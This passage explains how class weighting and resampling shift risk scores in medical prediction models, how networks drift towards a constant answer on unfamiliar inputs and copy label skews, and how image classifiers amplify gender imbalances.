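When β = 0.5, the formula reduces to q = p, the result for ordinary cross-entropy. The formula also means that the model's odds equal the true odds multiplied by β/(1 − β), which is 9 for β = 0.9 and 99 for β = 0.99. Caplin and colleagues prove that the same formula holds when the weights are applied to squared error or any other smooth, strictly proper loss.

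| True risk | Best score at β = 0.5 | At β = 0.9 | At β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8.3% | 50% |
| 2% | 2% | 15.5% | 66.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 99% |

A weighted loss is therefore not proper, and a network that minimises it should overstate the risk. Caplin and colleagues call a model loss-calibrated if replacing every instance of one score with another would never lower the training loss. For a proper loss, this is the same as ordinary calibration. For a weighted loss, it means that the scores follow the formula, and the X-ray networks' scores nearly did so at all three weights. On this account, the networks had estimated the risks well, and the weights had only changed the scale of the scores.

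The weights also change the gap between groups. If the true risk is 1% in one group and 2% in another, a β of 0.99 widens the gap from 1 percentage point to 17, but the ratio between the two risks falls from 2 to 1.3. At higher risks the gap in points shrinks, with 10% and 50% becoming 92% and 99%. The ratio of the two groups' odds never changes. So whether class weighting amplifies or dampens a group-label imbalance depends on how common the outcome is and on whether one measures the imbalance in points, ratios or odds.

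### Undoing the shift or moving the threshold

Solving the formula for p recovers the true risk from a weighted score:

p = (1 − β)q / (β + (1 − 2β)q).

At β = 0.99, the correction turns a score of 50% back into 1%. When Caplin and colleagues applied it to the X-ray scores, they became calibrated without further training or data. Caplin and colleagues think averaging many networks probably helped, because single networks are often overconfident. A hospital that used only one network could not rely on the correction as much.

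Another option is to leave the loss unweighted and change the score threshold for flagging a patient. Suppose that missing a pneumonia case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging a patient is then worthwhile when 99p > 1 − p, which is when the risk p is above 1%. A network trained with β = 0.99 and a threshold of 50% flags the same patients, provided that both networks are at their optimum. In general, a threshold of 50% on the weighted score is equivalent to a threshold of 1 − β on the unweighted one.

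Moving the threshold keeps the score as a risk that a doctor can explain to a patient, and it lets hospitals with different priorities use different thresholds with the same network. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) describes a threshold as a judgement about the relative harms of unnecessary and missed treatment. Treating everyone with a risk above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. However, a threshold still turns probabilities into hard decisions, which can amplify a group imbalance, as the COMPAS cut-off did.

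### The case for weighting

If the two methods flag the same patients at the optimum, weighting can help only by changing what a network learns before it gets there. A network with limited data or capacity cannot learn everything, and weighting might help it avoid the errors that matter most. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on chest X-rays in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained some networks with pneumonia weighted at 99 to 1 and others without weights, then converted the unweighted networks' predictions with the formula above. They scored all the networks on the weighted loss, which only the weighted networks had been trained on.

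The unweighted networks had the lower weighted loss in all five runs and after every pass through the training data. The researchers found the same reversal with a different type of network that classified everyday images. Both kinds of X-ray network did best within the first ten passes, so stopping training too early does not explain the result.

The proposed explanation is that weighting pushes scores towards the top of the scale, where further learning has less effect on the loss. At a β of 0.99, patients with true risks of 30% and 70% should get scores of 97.7% and 99.6%, a difference of only two points, compared with 40 without weights. This explanation comes from a theoretical model of learning, and two tasks are too few to show that weighting always does harm. Still, the results show that a developer who cares 99 times as much about missed cases as about false alarms should not assume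 that training with a 99-to-1 loss will produce the best network for that goal.

### Imbalance corrections in medical risk prediction

Many medical studies rebalance the data instead of the loss. Undersampling discards negative cases until the two classes are the same size, and oversampling duplicates positive ones. SMOTE, a popular variant of oversampling, creates artificial positive cases by interpolating between real ones. Caplin and colleagues point out that resampling and weighting shift the best score in the same way. Balancing data with ten negatives for each positive is equivalent to setting β to 10/11.

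Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested these methods on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of whom had malignant tumours. With no correction and a threshold of 50%, a logistic regression detected only 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. All three corrections raised detection to around 70% but also produced more false alarms. Lowering the threshold on the uncorrected model to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had much the same effect. None of the corrections improved the ranking of patients by risk. The corrected models overstated the risk so much that treating everyone with a predicted risk above 30% would have been worse than treating no one.

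The overstatement was about as large as the formula predicts. The training data had 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one, so balancing should multiply the predicted odds of malignancy by 4.2, which raises the log-odds by 1.44. The measured overstatement in log-odds ranged from 1.32 to 1.50.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, extended the comparison to ten medical datasets with 605,842 patients. They retrained published models on the original data and on data balanced in each of the three ways. The table compares some of their results with the shift the formula predicts. The numbers are calibration intercepts, the amount one would have to add to the predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. Negative values mean the model overstates the risk.

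| Task and model | Share of positive cases | Original data | Predicted after balancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −0.09 | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −0.20 | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
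| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −0.05 | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The formula fits undersampling well in these four tasks but less well elsewhere in the study. In a model of low blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, for instance, the shift was about half the predicted size. The corrections worsened calibration and brought almost no benefit. How often a model ranked a positive case above a negative one typically fell by between 0.002 and 0.01. The one clear improvement, from 0.88 to 0.91, came from undersampling more than three million blood-sugar readings in intensive care, but there the average squared error rose from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data and adjusting the threshold.

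Some models shift very little, as boosted trees did after oversampling in the last row of the table. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found the same with class weights, which raised the average calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.058 across five datasets and two kinds of tree model. Liu concludes that altering the data causes the harm, not reweighting the loss. This does not hold as a general rule, since weighting alone shifted the X-ray networks' scores a great deal.

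A likelier explanation is that these tree models hedge very little between the two labels on their training data. The formula multiplies the odds, so it leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. Liu let the trees in one of the two models, a random forest, grow until they separated the training examples almost completely. If a final branch contains only positive cases, it gives a probability of 1 whatever their weight. The forest's intermediate probabilities come from averaging many such trees, not from the balance of cases within a branch. Weighting and duplication shift a model's probabilities only to the extent that the model hedges during training.

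Undersampling increased calibration error far more in Liu's tests, from 0.008 to 0.395 in a dataset with 70 negatives for each positive. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set left after undersampling, about 50 examples, because a second random sample of that size did equally badly. However, that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having few examples from that of a distorted base rate.

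Correcting the scores afterwards often works, but not always. Liu fitted a simple S-shaped curve to held-out data and cut the error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. The exact formula did not repair the scores after SMOTE, which changes what positive cases look like as well as how many there are. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues compared six algorithms in 18 simulated settings in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (2024). They found that correcting only the average risk often left the individual risks too extreme or too moderate. Their simulations also provide the best remaining argument for rebalancing. When only 2% of cases were positive, rebalancing helped support vector machines and random forests rank cases more accurately. In a few settings, it also made these models slightly better calibrated once the researchers had corrected the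 average risk.

Medical papers from 2026 still use these corrections, with mixed results. *Machine learning for Alzheimer’s disease progression under extreme class imbalance* (2026) tested class weights, which *Tipping the Balance* did not. A weight of 185 on positive cases lowered the ranking score of the paper's best model from 0.912 to 0.901. *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) removed the class weights from three models that predict death from liver cancer and found only modest changes. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* (2026) reports that all its models overstated the risk of death and attributes this to aggressive correction, although its test data included only 13 deaths.

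*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a hospital warning system whose developers rejected oversampling because it would distort the base rate. But they weighted positive cases 22 times as heavily as negative ones, which shifts the loss-minimising score as much as full oversampling would. With their event rate of 4.4%, a patient of average risk should get a score of about 50% before any correction.

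### One answer for two groups

Class weights are meant to move a model's scores away from the true frequencies. Unweighted training can also give the wrong probability for a whole group if the model cannot distinguish that group from another. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two groups of patients. The outcome occurs in 50% of the first group and 30% of the second, and the second group makes up 10% of the data. The model has to give both groups the same probability, and cross-entropy is lowest when that probability equals the overall frequency, 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 48%.

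The predicted probability is then wrong by 2 percentage points for the majority and 18 for the minority. Like the earlier model that gave 40% to everyone in two groups of equal size, this one is calibrated overall but not within either group. It also dampens the group-label imbalance completely, from 20 points in the data to zero in its outputs.

The problem adds little to the loss. A model that could tell the groups apart would have an average cross-entropy only 0.0074 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) lower, about 1% of the total. The table shows how this difference depends on the size of the minority.

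| Minority's share of the data | Best single answer | Error for the majority | Error for the minority | Excess loss per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 10 points | 0.021 |
| 10% | 48% | 2 points | 18 points | 0.0074 |
| 1% | 49.8% | 0.2 points | 19.8 points | 0.0008 |

The group calibration theorem guarantees little for small groups because, as the minority shrinks, the excess loss falls even though the error for each of its members grows.

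The excess loss is also the most that training could gain from finding a feature that separates the groups, such as a subtle difference in the images. Whether that gain matters depends on the amount of data. With a minority of 1% and 1,000 examples, a perfect separating feature would lower the total loss by about 0.8 nats. Adding an irrelevant parameter to a simple statistical model typically lowers the training loss by about 0.5 nats by fitting noise, so the useful feature would be hard to distinguish from noise. With a million examples, the gain would be about 800 nats, and training would favour using the feature if the network were flexible enough to learn it.

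Reweighting the groups would move error from the minority to the majority, but it would not solve the problem by itself. If each minority patient counted nine times, the two groups would have equal influence and the best single answer would be 40%, which is wrong by 10 points for both. This weighting would also nearly triple the gain from telling the groups apart, from 0.0074 to 0.021, which might help the network find a feature that separates them, if the images contain one. If the images don't, the developers need other information, such as the patient's medical history.

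### Inputs unlike the training data

In the two-group example, the minority's patients look the same as everyone else, but other patients may look unlike almost anything in the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions in such cases often drift towards one constant answer, although researchers had long expected them to be erratic and overconfident. They call this answer the optimal constant solution, the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For cross-entropy it is the overall frequency of each label in the training data, and for squared error it is the average of the training values. The 48% in the two-group example is a constant solution of this kind.

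The study covered eight datasets. Some of the unfamiliar inputs were artificial, such as corrupted photographs of everyday objects and blurred faces. Others were natural, such as sketches of objects that the network had seen only in photographs, product reviews by new users, and close-up images of skin from patients in different countries. The researchers used three losses: cross-entropy, squared error, and a loss for networks that predict both a value and its uncertainty. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a second classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The network's predictions were generally closer to the constant solution when the two were easier to tell apart.

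Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's internal signals. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. The weights respond strongly to patterns that were common in training, so an unfamiliar input produces a weaker signal, which weakens further at each layer. The constants do not depend on the input, so they come to dominate the output as the signal fades. In the trained networks the researchers examined, the constants alone produced an answer close to the optimal constant solution. The researchers proved parts of this account for a simplified type of network.

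They also report exceptions. When they altered images of handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its predictions moved further from the constant solution. Adding random bright and dark specks to images of faces had the same effect on a network that estimated age. It guessed higher ages as the specks increased, and the researchers suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A feature unusual in the training data can therefore push a prediction in a particular direction if it resembles something the network has learned to use.

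The product-review test is weaker evidence than some of the others because the researchers kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so this choice may itself have brought the predictions closer to the constant. The measure of unfamiliarity also has a limit that matters for minorities, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. A distinctive subset of the training data would count as very unfamiliar, even if the network predicts well for it, because a classifier can easily pick it out.

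In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) expect the drift in networks with many inputs, internal steps that keep signals within a fixed range, or outputs that must be probabilities. A network without these limits that predicts a number from a few inputs tends to diverge instead. For example, if it learns a curve from a limited range, it may continue in a straight line outside that range, and its error grows without bound. However, probability outputs do not guarantee a drift to the base rate, and the paper cites earlier work showing that some common networks can become almost certain of an answer far from their training data.

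For people unlike most of the training data, the drift would replace an individual prediction with the training population's base rate. In the two-group example, a minority patient with a very unusual image would get a score near 48%, although the rate in that patient's group is 30%. If the minority had the higher rate, the same drift would understate its risk. The study did not compare demographic groups, and its closest test used skin images, so it is still uncertain how often this happens to real patients.

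Class weights also change the constant. If 1% of the training images show pneumonia, an unweighted network's predictions should drift towards 1%, and those of a network trained with β at 0.99 towards 50%. Neither number depends much on the patient. Correcting the weighted score turns the 50% back into 1%. Any fixed threshold then gives all such patients the same decision, which depends only on whether the threshold is above or below the base rate.

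Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training task so that the constant answer is a cautious one. In their experiments, a correct classification scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer scored 0. Networks that learned to predict these rewards declined more often as the images became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers almost never did, because declining was not one of their training labels. A medical system could use a similar option to refer unusual patients to a doctor. Without that option, the error may be hard to notice. Rocha and colleagues argue that drifting to a constant can be more dangerous than diverging, because a plausible mid-range number raises less suspicion than an absurd one.

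## A classifier that copies a labelling skew affecting only cats

Hedging gives the lowest average loss on new cases, but a large network can lower its training loss further by fitting every training label, including the wrong ones, which researchers call interpolation. An interpolating network no longer hedges on its training examples, so the argument from cross-entropy does not guarantee that its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. An experiment with mislabelled cats showed that such a network's final answers can still match those frequencies.

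### The cat experiment

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs and ships. They relabelled the images as "animal" or "object", then changed each training cat's label to "object" with 30% probability. Cats make up a tenth of the 50,000 training images, so about 3% of all labels were wrong. They then trained a WideResNet, a large image-recognition network, until it made no errors on the altered labels.

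Few of the training labels were wrong, but the network still classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects. Other animals were largely unaffected. The labels did not distinguish cats from dogs or deer, so the network must have learned the difference from the images alone.

The result is also surprising because copying the skew makes the network less accurate, just as sampling pronouns is less accurate than always choosing the likelier one. Always answering "animal" would be right for every cat and match 70% of labels altered like the training labels. Answering "object" for a random 30% of cats is right for only 70% of cats and matches 58% of altered labels. The network therefore behaves like a sampler from the label frequencies rather than the best classifier. Nakkiran and Bansal do not expect more data to change this if the network grows with the data and keeps fitting every training label.

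### The feature calibration conjecture

Generalization usually means that a model's error rate is about the same on new inputs as on its training data. Distributional generalization extends this to many other statistics of the inputs and outputs, such as the share of cats classified as objects. An interpolating classifier reproduces its training labels exactly, so if it generalizes in this wider sense, its outputs on new inputs will have the same frequencies as those labels.

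This cannot hold for every possible statistic, because the classifier still gets individual images wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal therefore limit the claim to distinguishable features. A feature L divides the inputs into parts, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It is distinguishable, with error ε, if a model of the same kind, trained on the same number of examples labelled with L, would put a new input in the right part with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The feature calibration conjecture is that, for every such feature,

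(L(x), f(x)) ≈ (L(x), y), to within ε.

Here x is a new input, f(x) is the interpolating classifier's answer, and y is a label drawn the same way as the training labels. "Within ε" means that the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the two sides. In words, if a type of model could learn to recognise a group, the frequencies of its answers within that group will match the label frequencies there, even when it isn't trained to recognise the group.

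The condition explains why a simpler, fully connected network did not copy the cat skew. That network has an error rate of nearly 40% on the ten classes and cannot reliably tell cats from dogs, so it cannot treat cats differently.

Like the calibration guarantees for risk scores, the conjecture taken literally implies little about small groups. A WideResNet has an error rate of about 4% on the ten classes. Mislabelled cats are 3% of all images, so an error of four percentage points would allow the network to label anywhere from none to 70% of cats as objects. The observed match was much closer.

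### Why nearest neighbours copy the skew

Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. This classifier interpolates because every training example is its own nearest neighbour.

If cats are distinguishable to this classifier, the training image nearest to a new cat is almost always another cat. About 30% of training cats have the label "object", so the new cat gets that label about 30% of the time. The proof bounds the error in this estimate in two steps. Replacing the new input's group with its neighbour's group adds an error of at most ε. Replacing the neighbour with a randomly drawn example adds at most δ, which measures how far the neighbours of random new inputs are from a random sample. The total error is at most ε + δ, regardless of the number of dimensions or the measure of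 similarity.

The proof fails if several neighbours vote, because mislabelled cats will rarely be in the majority. Nakkiran and Bansal suggest, but do not prove, that large networks act locally, much like a single-nearest-neighbour classifier.

Later work supports part of this account. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) flipped labels at random in several image datasets and trained networks to interpolation. As the training sets grew, the error rate on correctly labelled test images levelled off at roughly the share of flipped labels, as it would for a sampler. They call this tempered overfitting, and say that nobody had explained why the error rate should match the share of flipped labels. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) has since proved that some interpolating networks overfit in this way.

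### Other models and datasets

Nakkiran and Bansal tested the conjecture with increasingly fine features. The coarsest feature groups all inputs together, so the predictions only need to match the overall label frequencies. They made the largest CIFAR-10 class ten times as common as the smallest and trained several kinds of classifier, with test errors from 9% to 41%. Even the inaccurate classifiers predicted each label about as often as it occurred in the data, although the match was looser for a kernel method, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) also finds that image classifiers keep the right overall frequencies when training on wrong labels has made many of their individual predictions incorrect.

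In another test, they relabelled a share p of one CIFAR-10 class as a second class and varied p from 0 to 1. The best classifier would ignore the wrong labels while p was below 0.5 and switch completely to the second class above that. Instead, the WideResNet's share of wrong answers rose roughly in line with p. It also copied a more complicated pattern, in which each class kept half its labels and had 30% and 20% changed to two other classes. Decision trees did the same with DNA sequences, wines and mushrooms, as did a kernel method with handwritten digits.

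Simple networks can copy a skew too, if they can recognise the classes. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) gave every handwritten digit in a training set a random wrong label. A fully connected network trained on these labels named the correct digit for only 0.5% of new images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The best classifier for those labels would also avoid the correct digit, so this test does not show that the network was sampling.

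Two of Nakkiran and Bansal's tests used unaltered labels. AlexNet, an early image classifier, gets only 56.5% of images right in ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, but it almost always recognises a dog as a dog. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet classified 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, although it misjudged whether a dog was a terrier 9% of the time. The other test used the CelebA photographs and the label "attractive", which a network predicted correctly for about 80% of new images. The share it called attractive still matched the share labelled attractive within groups defined by attributes such as being male or wearing lipstick. The network therefore reproduced a group imbalance in human judgements, with no information about the groups except the pictures.

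Feature calibration allows a model to call the right number of men blond while choosing the wrong men. It is therefore compatible with a result in *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which found that ordinary training on CelebA left a large gap in accuracy between training and test images of blond men. The paper also proves that differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example, keeps average statistics such as accuracy close between training and new data. With a privacy parameter of 0.1, no such statistic can differ by more than about five percentage points, but at 1 the limit is 46 points.

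### Chance errors and voting

The training sample seems to largely determine which cats the network gets wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 kernel classifiers on different samples of handwritten digits, with 40% of the zeros labelled as ones. For a typical test image, the share of classifiers giving each answer was close to the label frequencies, with an average distance of 0.036. A low average was easier to reach because nine of the ten digits it covers had unaltered labels.

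The same randomness may help explain why two classifiers trained on separate data agreed with each other about as often as each was correct. Two classifiers that sampled their labels independently would agree on 58% of the cats, and each would match an altered label equally often.

If the errors are partly random, combining many models should remove them. When each model has a 30% chance of labelling a given cat an object, the majority vote is almost always "animal". Nakkiran and Bansal found that random forests and groups of networks come closer to the best classifier and do not satisfy the conjecture. If 60% of the cats had the wrong label, a vote would instead raise the share of cats classified as objects from 60% to nearly 100%.

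Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, separates the label noise a model stores from the noise that affects its answers to new inputs. Every interpolating model stores all the noise in its training labels. On an artificial task where the best possible error rate is 15%, a single decision tree was 13.1 percentage points above that minimum and a nearest-neighbour classifier was 12.5 points above it. A perfect sampler would be 10 points above it. A random forest fitted the same training labels but was only 0.5 points above the minimum, so interpolation alone is not enough to make a model copy a skew.

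### Stopping before the labels are memorised

Networks usually learn patterns shared by many examples before they fit individual wrong labels. A WideResNet stopped early in the cat experiment does not label 30% of cats as objects, either in the training set or in new images. Nakkiran and Bansal compared the errors on training and test images throughout a similar training run. As the network fitted more of the wrong labels, it made the same kinds of error on new images at nearly the same rate. Penalising complicated solutions in a kernel method had much the same effect as stopping early.

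Mallinar and colleagues found that networks stopped at the best moment came close to the best possible classifier as the training set grew, even when many labels were wrong. In their test with two groups of handwritten digits, a fully connected network came close after one pass over the data, but the same network trained until it fit every training label kept reproducing the label noise.

### Final answers and probabilities

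Feature calibration concerns the labels a classifier outputs, whereas ordinary calibration concerns its probabilities. A network that minimised the expected cross-entropy would give every cat a 30% probability of being an object, so it would label every cat "animal".

Suppose an interpolating network instead gives a probability of 0.99 to "object" for 30% of new cats and to "animal" for the rest. Its answers match the label frequencies, but its probabilities are badly calibrated. On new cats with labels altered in the same way, its average cross-entropy would be 1.94, compared with 0.61 for the network that gives "object" a probability of 0.3 for every cat. A network that reproduces the skew in its final answers may therefore be overfitting, even though reproducing it in the probabilities is optimal. Nakkiran and Bansal also found the effect in decision trees and support vector machines,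 which do not minimise a proper loss, so the choice of loss cannot explain it.

### When the wrong labels affect one group of people

Suppose assessors wrongly reject 30% of the qualified applicants from one group, and a developer trains a model on their decisions. If the model interpolates and could learn to recognise qualified applicants from that group, the conjecture predicts that it will reject about 30% of them too. As with the income scores, removing group membership from the inputs will make little difference if other features reveal it. A model that estimated the probability of acceptance well and used a 50% threshold would accept clearly qualified applicants from both groups, although it might still reject borderline ones.

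Medical studies have tested whether it matters that a model can recognise the groups, using models that did not necessarily fit every training label. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, for eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute. When a classifier could not easily distinguish the groups in the images, the wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. When it could, as with sex in chest X-rays, accuracy fell mainly for the mislabelled group.

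In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect dense breast tissue in mammograms. In one subgroup at a time, they changed the label from dense to not dense for 30% of patients in the second-highest density category. Three subgroups each contained the images from one manufacturer's scanners, which a network could identify perfectly. Another was a random third of the images, which a network could not identify at all. They set the threshold so that 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense" would be flagged as dense, using validation labels that were either correct or had the same errors as the training labels. The table gives the share of truly dense images that the network detected in the affected subgroup.

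| Mislabelled subgroup | Share of images | Trained on correct labels | Trained on wrong labels, correct threshold data | Trained on wrong labels, wrong threshold data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| Random third | 33.3% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

For Fujifilm and GE, the two small makers, the harm stayed mostly within the affected subgroup. For Hologic, most of the harm came from the threshold. About a fifth of the images labelled "not dense" were then actually dense, so flagging even half of those dense images would nearly use up the 10% allowance. The threshold had to rise, so the network missed many dense images that it had ranked correctly. Clean validation labels would have prevented most of this loss, but not the losses for Fujifilm and GE.

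### Models that see their data once or a few times

The cat result applies directly only to models that fit nearly all their training labels, as the WideResNet did after 200 passes over its images. A language model trained for a single pass over a very large text corpus has little chance to memorise each continuation, so the early-stopping results are a better guide. Such a model should reproduce a 30% skew in its probabilities and in sampled text, but not when it always outputs the most likely word.

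The size of the collection matters as well as the number of passes. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) argues that repeating text risks excessive memorisation when the model still retains what it learned from the previous pass, which is more likely with a small collection.

Fine-tuning on example answers often uses small datasets. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on worked solutions, keeping the total number of training steps fixed. After one pass over 51,200 examples, the model's most likely next token was correct 76% of the time on training text. This rose to 98% after 16 passes over 3,200 examples and 100% after 32 passes over 1,600. The average score on difficult test questions also rose, from 17% to 39%, which gives developers a reason to train until the model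 has memorised its examples.

A model trained in this way could copy a skew in the example answers even if it always chooses the most likely word, but Kopiczko and colleagues did not test for this. One of their results also suggests that not every memorised error carries over. After 16 passes over solutions that all ended in a wrong answer, the model scored 40.0% on a mathematics competition, slightly above the 37.3% it scored after training on correct solutions.

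## Image classifiers that exaggerate the link between group and label

imSitu is a collection of photographs labelled with the activity in each picture and the people and objects involved. In its training pictures of cooking, the cook is a woman 67% of the time and a man 33% of the time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model on these pictures, and when it labelled new pictures as cooking, it named a woman as the cook 84% of the time. The gap between women and men had grown from about 33 percentage points to 68. The network trained on mislabelled cats copied a skew at roughly its original size, but this model went well beyond its data.

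The study covered 212 activities and about 60,000 pictures. The model scores every combination of an activity and the words for its roles, such as "cooking" with "woman" as the cook, and outputs the one with the highest score. Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification on test pictures averaged 4.2 percentage points across all activities, and was 4.0 points in a second task, in which a model labelled the objects and the person's gender in COCO photographs. On a separate set of imSitu pictures, 46% of the activities showed amplification, and the most lopsided activities tended to show more.

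Rudolph, Shech and Tamir use the cooking example in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* to argue that people who accept the bias in the training data would still have a reason to intervene. Which intervention makes sense depends on where the extra imbalance comes from.

### How a hard decision turns 60% into 100%

Suppose that 60% of the pictures of group A and 40% of the pictures of group B are positive, and that group is the only clue to the label. Cross-entropy is then minimised by predicting a probability of 0.6 for everyone in A and 0.4 for everyone in B, which reproduces the imbalance exactly. But if the classifier has to give each picture its more likely label, it labels all of group A positive and all of group B negative. The gap between the groups' positive rates grows from 20 percentage points to 100. For the same reason, a language model that always chooses the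 most likely word produces text with no male nurses.

Clearer pictures leave less uncertainty about the label, so a classifier has less room to exaggerate the link between group and label. The rows of the table differ only in how much information the pictures contain, and the probabilities are calibrated within each group in every row.

| Probabilities the model can give | Group A labelled positive | Group B labelled positive | Gap |
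|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for all of A, 0.4 for all of B | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3 points |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 61.1% | 38.9% | 22.2 points |
| 1 or 0 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, prove that if a calibrated model always picks the most likely label, no label's share of the predictions can exceed its true share by more than the average probability that the model gives to wrong labels. For group A, this limit is 48 percentage points in the first row, 32 in the third and zero in the last. The excess is usually smaller than the limit (40 points in the first row and 6.7 in the third), but some cases reach it.

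Uncertainty limits the size of the distortion but does not determine its direction. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap: A Causal Perspective on Bias Amplification*, give the example of a company that used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. If a model's only input is gender, a 50% threshold accepts every man and no woman. They add that a threshold can also shrink a gap. With rates of 60% and 90%, for instance, everyone would get a positive label and the gap would disappear.

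Dong and colleagues measured the effect in American voter records. For each voter, a data vendor supplies a probability for each racial group and a single label, usually the most likely group. In North Carolina, about 1.4 million of the voters studied describe themselves as African American, and the vendor's labels counted 28.2% fewer. Inaccurate probabilities caused 16.3 percentage points of this shortfall, and picking the most likely group caused the other 11.9. In 48 of the 50 states, the labels counted fewer voters of colour than the vendor's probabilities implied.

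### Correcting the totals

A model that labels one picture at a time cannot keep its totals in line with the data. Zhao and colleagues therefore required men's predicted share of each activity, across the whole set of predictions, to stay within five percentage points of their share in the training data. Their algorithm labels all the test pictures and checks the shares. If there are too few male cooks, it shifts the scores for cooking slightly from women towards men and labels the pictures again, repeating this up to 100 times. The labels that change are mostly on pictures where the competing labels had similar scores.

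This reduced the average amplification from 4.2 points to 2.5 in imSitu and from 4.0 to 2.1 in COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. The share of men among predicted cooks rose from 16% to 20%, still far below the 33% in the data. The method needs no retraining and no labels for the test pictures, but it assumes the test pictures have the same gender shares as the training pictures.

Dong and colleagues corrected the voter labels in a similar way, choosing them jointly so that the totals matched the sums of the probabilities. Accuracy in North Carolina fell only from 84.4% to 84.1%. Sampling each label from its probabilities also gave the right totals on average, but lowered accuracy to 77.6%.

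In COCO, an even simpler change worked better. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that Zhao's model predicted a man in 75.6% of the pictures, although only 71.2% showed one. They moved the threshold for "man" until the two shares matched, and the average amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Most of the measured amplification in COCO therefore seems to have come from the model predicting men too often overall, which a single threshold could correct for all 66 objects.

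The probabilities were also skewed in imSitu. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, trained a similar model. Amplification averaged 3.2 points in its probabilities and 9.7 points in its top predictions. Correcting the probabilities removed the amplification there but left 6.7 points in the top predictions, so choosing only the most likely answer accounted for about two thirds of the total.

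The remaining third departs from the cross-entropy optimum. Jia and colleagues suspect overfitting is the cause, because the probabilities became more extreme as the model began to overfit, but they did not test this directly.

### The BiasAmp measure

Wang and Russakovsky also found that Zhao's measure can get the direction of an imbalance wrong. In COCO, 56% of the people pictured with ovens are men, so the measure classed ovens as associated with men. But men are 71% of all the people in the dataset, so a woman in it is more likely than a man to be pictured with an oven.

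Another problem is that the measure mixes two kinds of error. In the model's predictions, men's share of keyboard pictures was 83%, compared with 70% in the data. The model named keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, so the exaggeration came from guessing that people near keyboards were men.

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement, BiasAmp, measures the two directions separately. The version for errors that run from group to label is

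BiasAmp = average over all pairs of group a and label t of s × [P(predicted t | a) − P(t | a)].

The sign s is +1 if the pair appears in the data more often than it would if group and label were unrelated, and −1 otherwise. A positive result means amplification, zero means reproduction, and a negative result means dampening.

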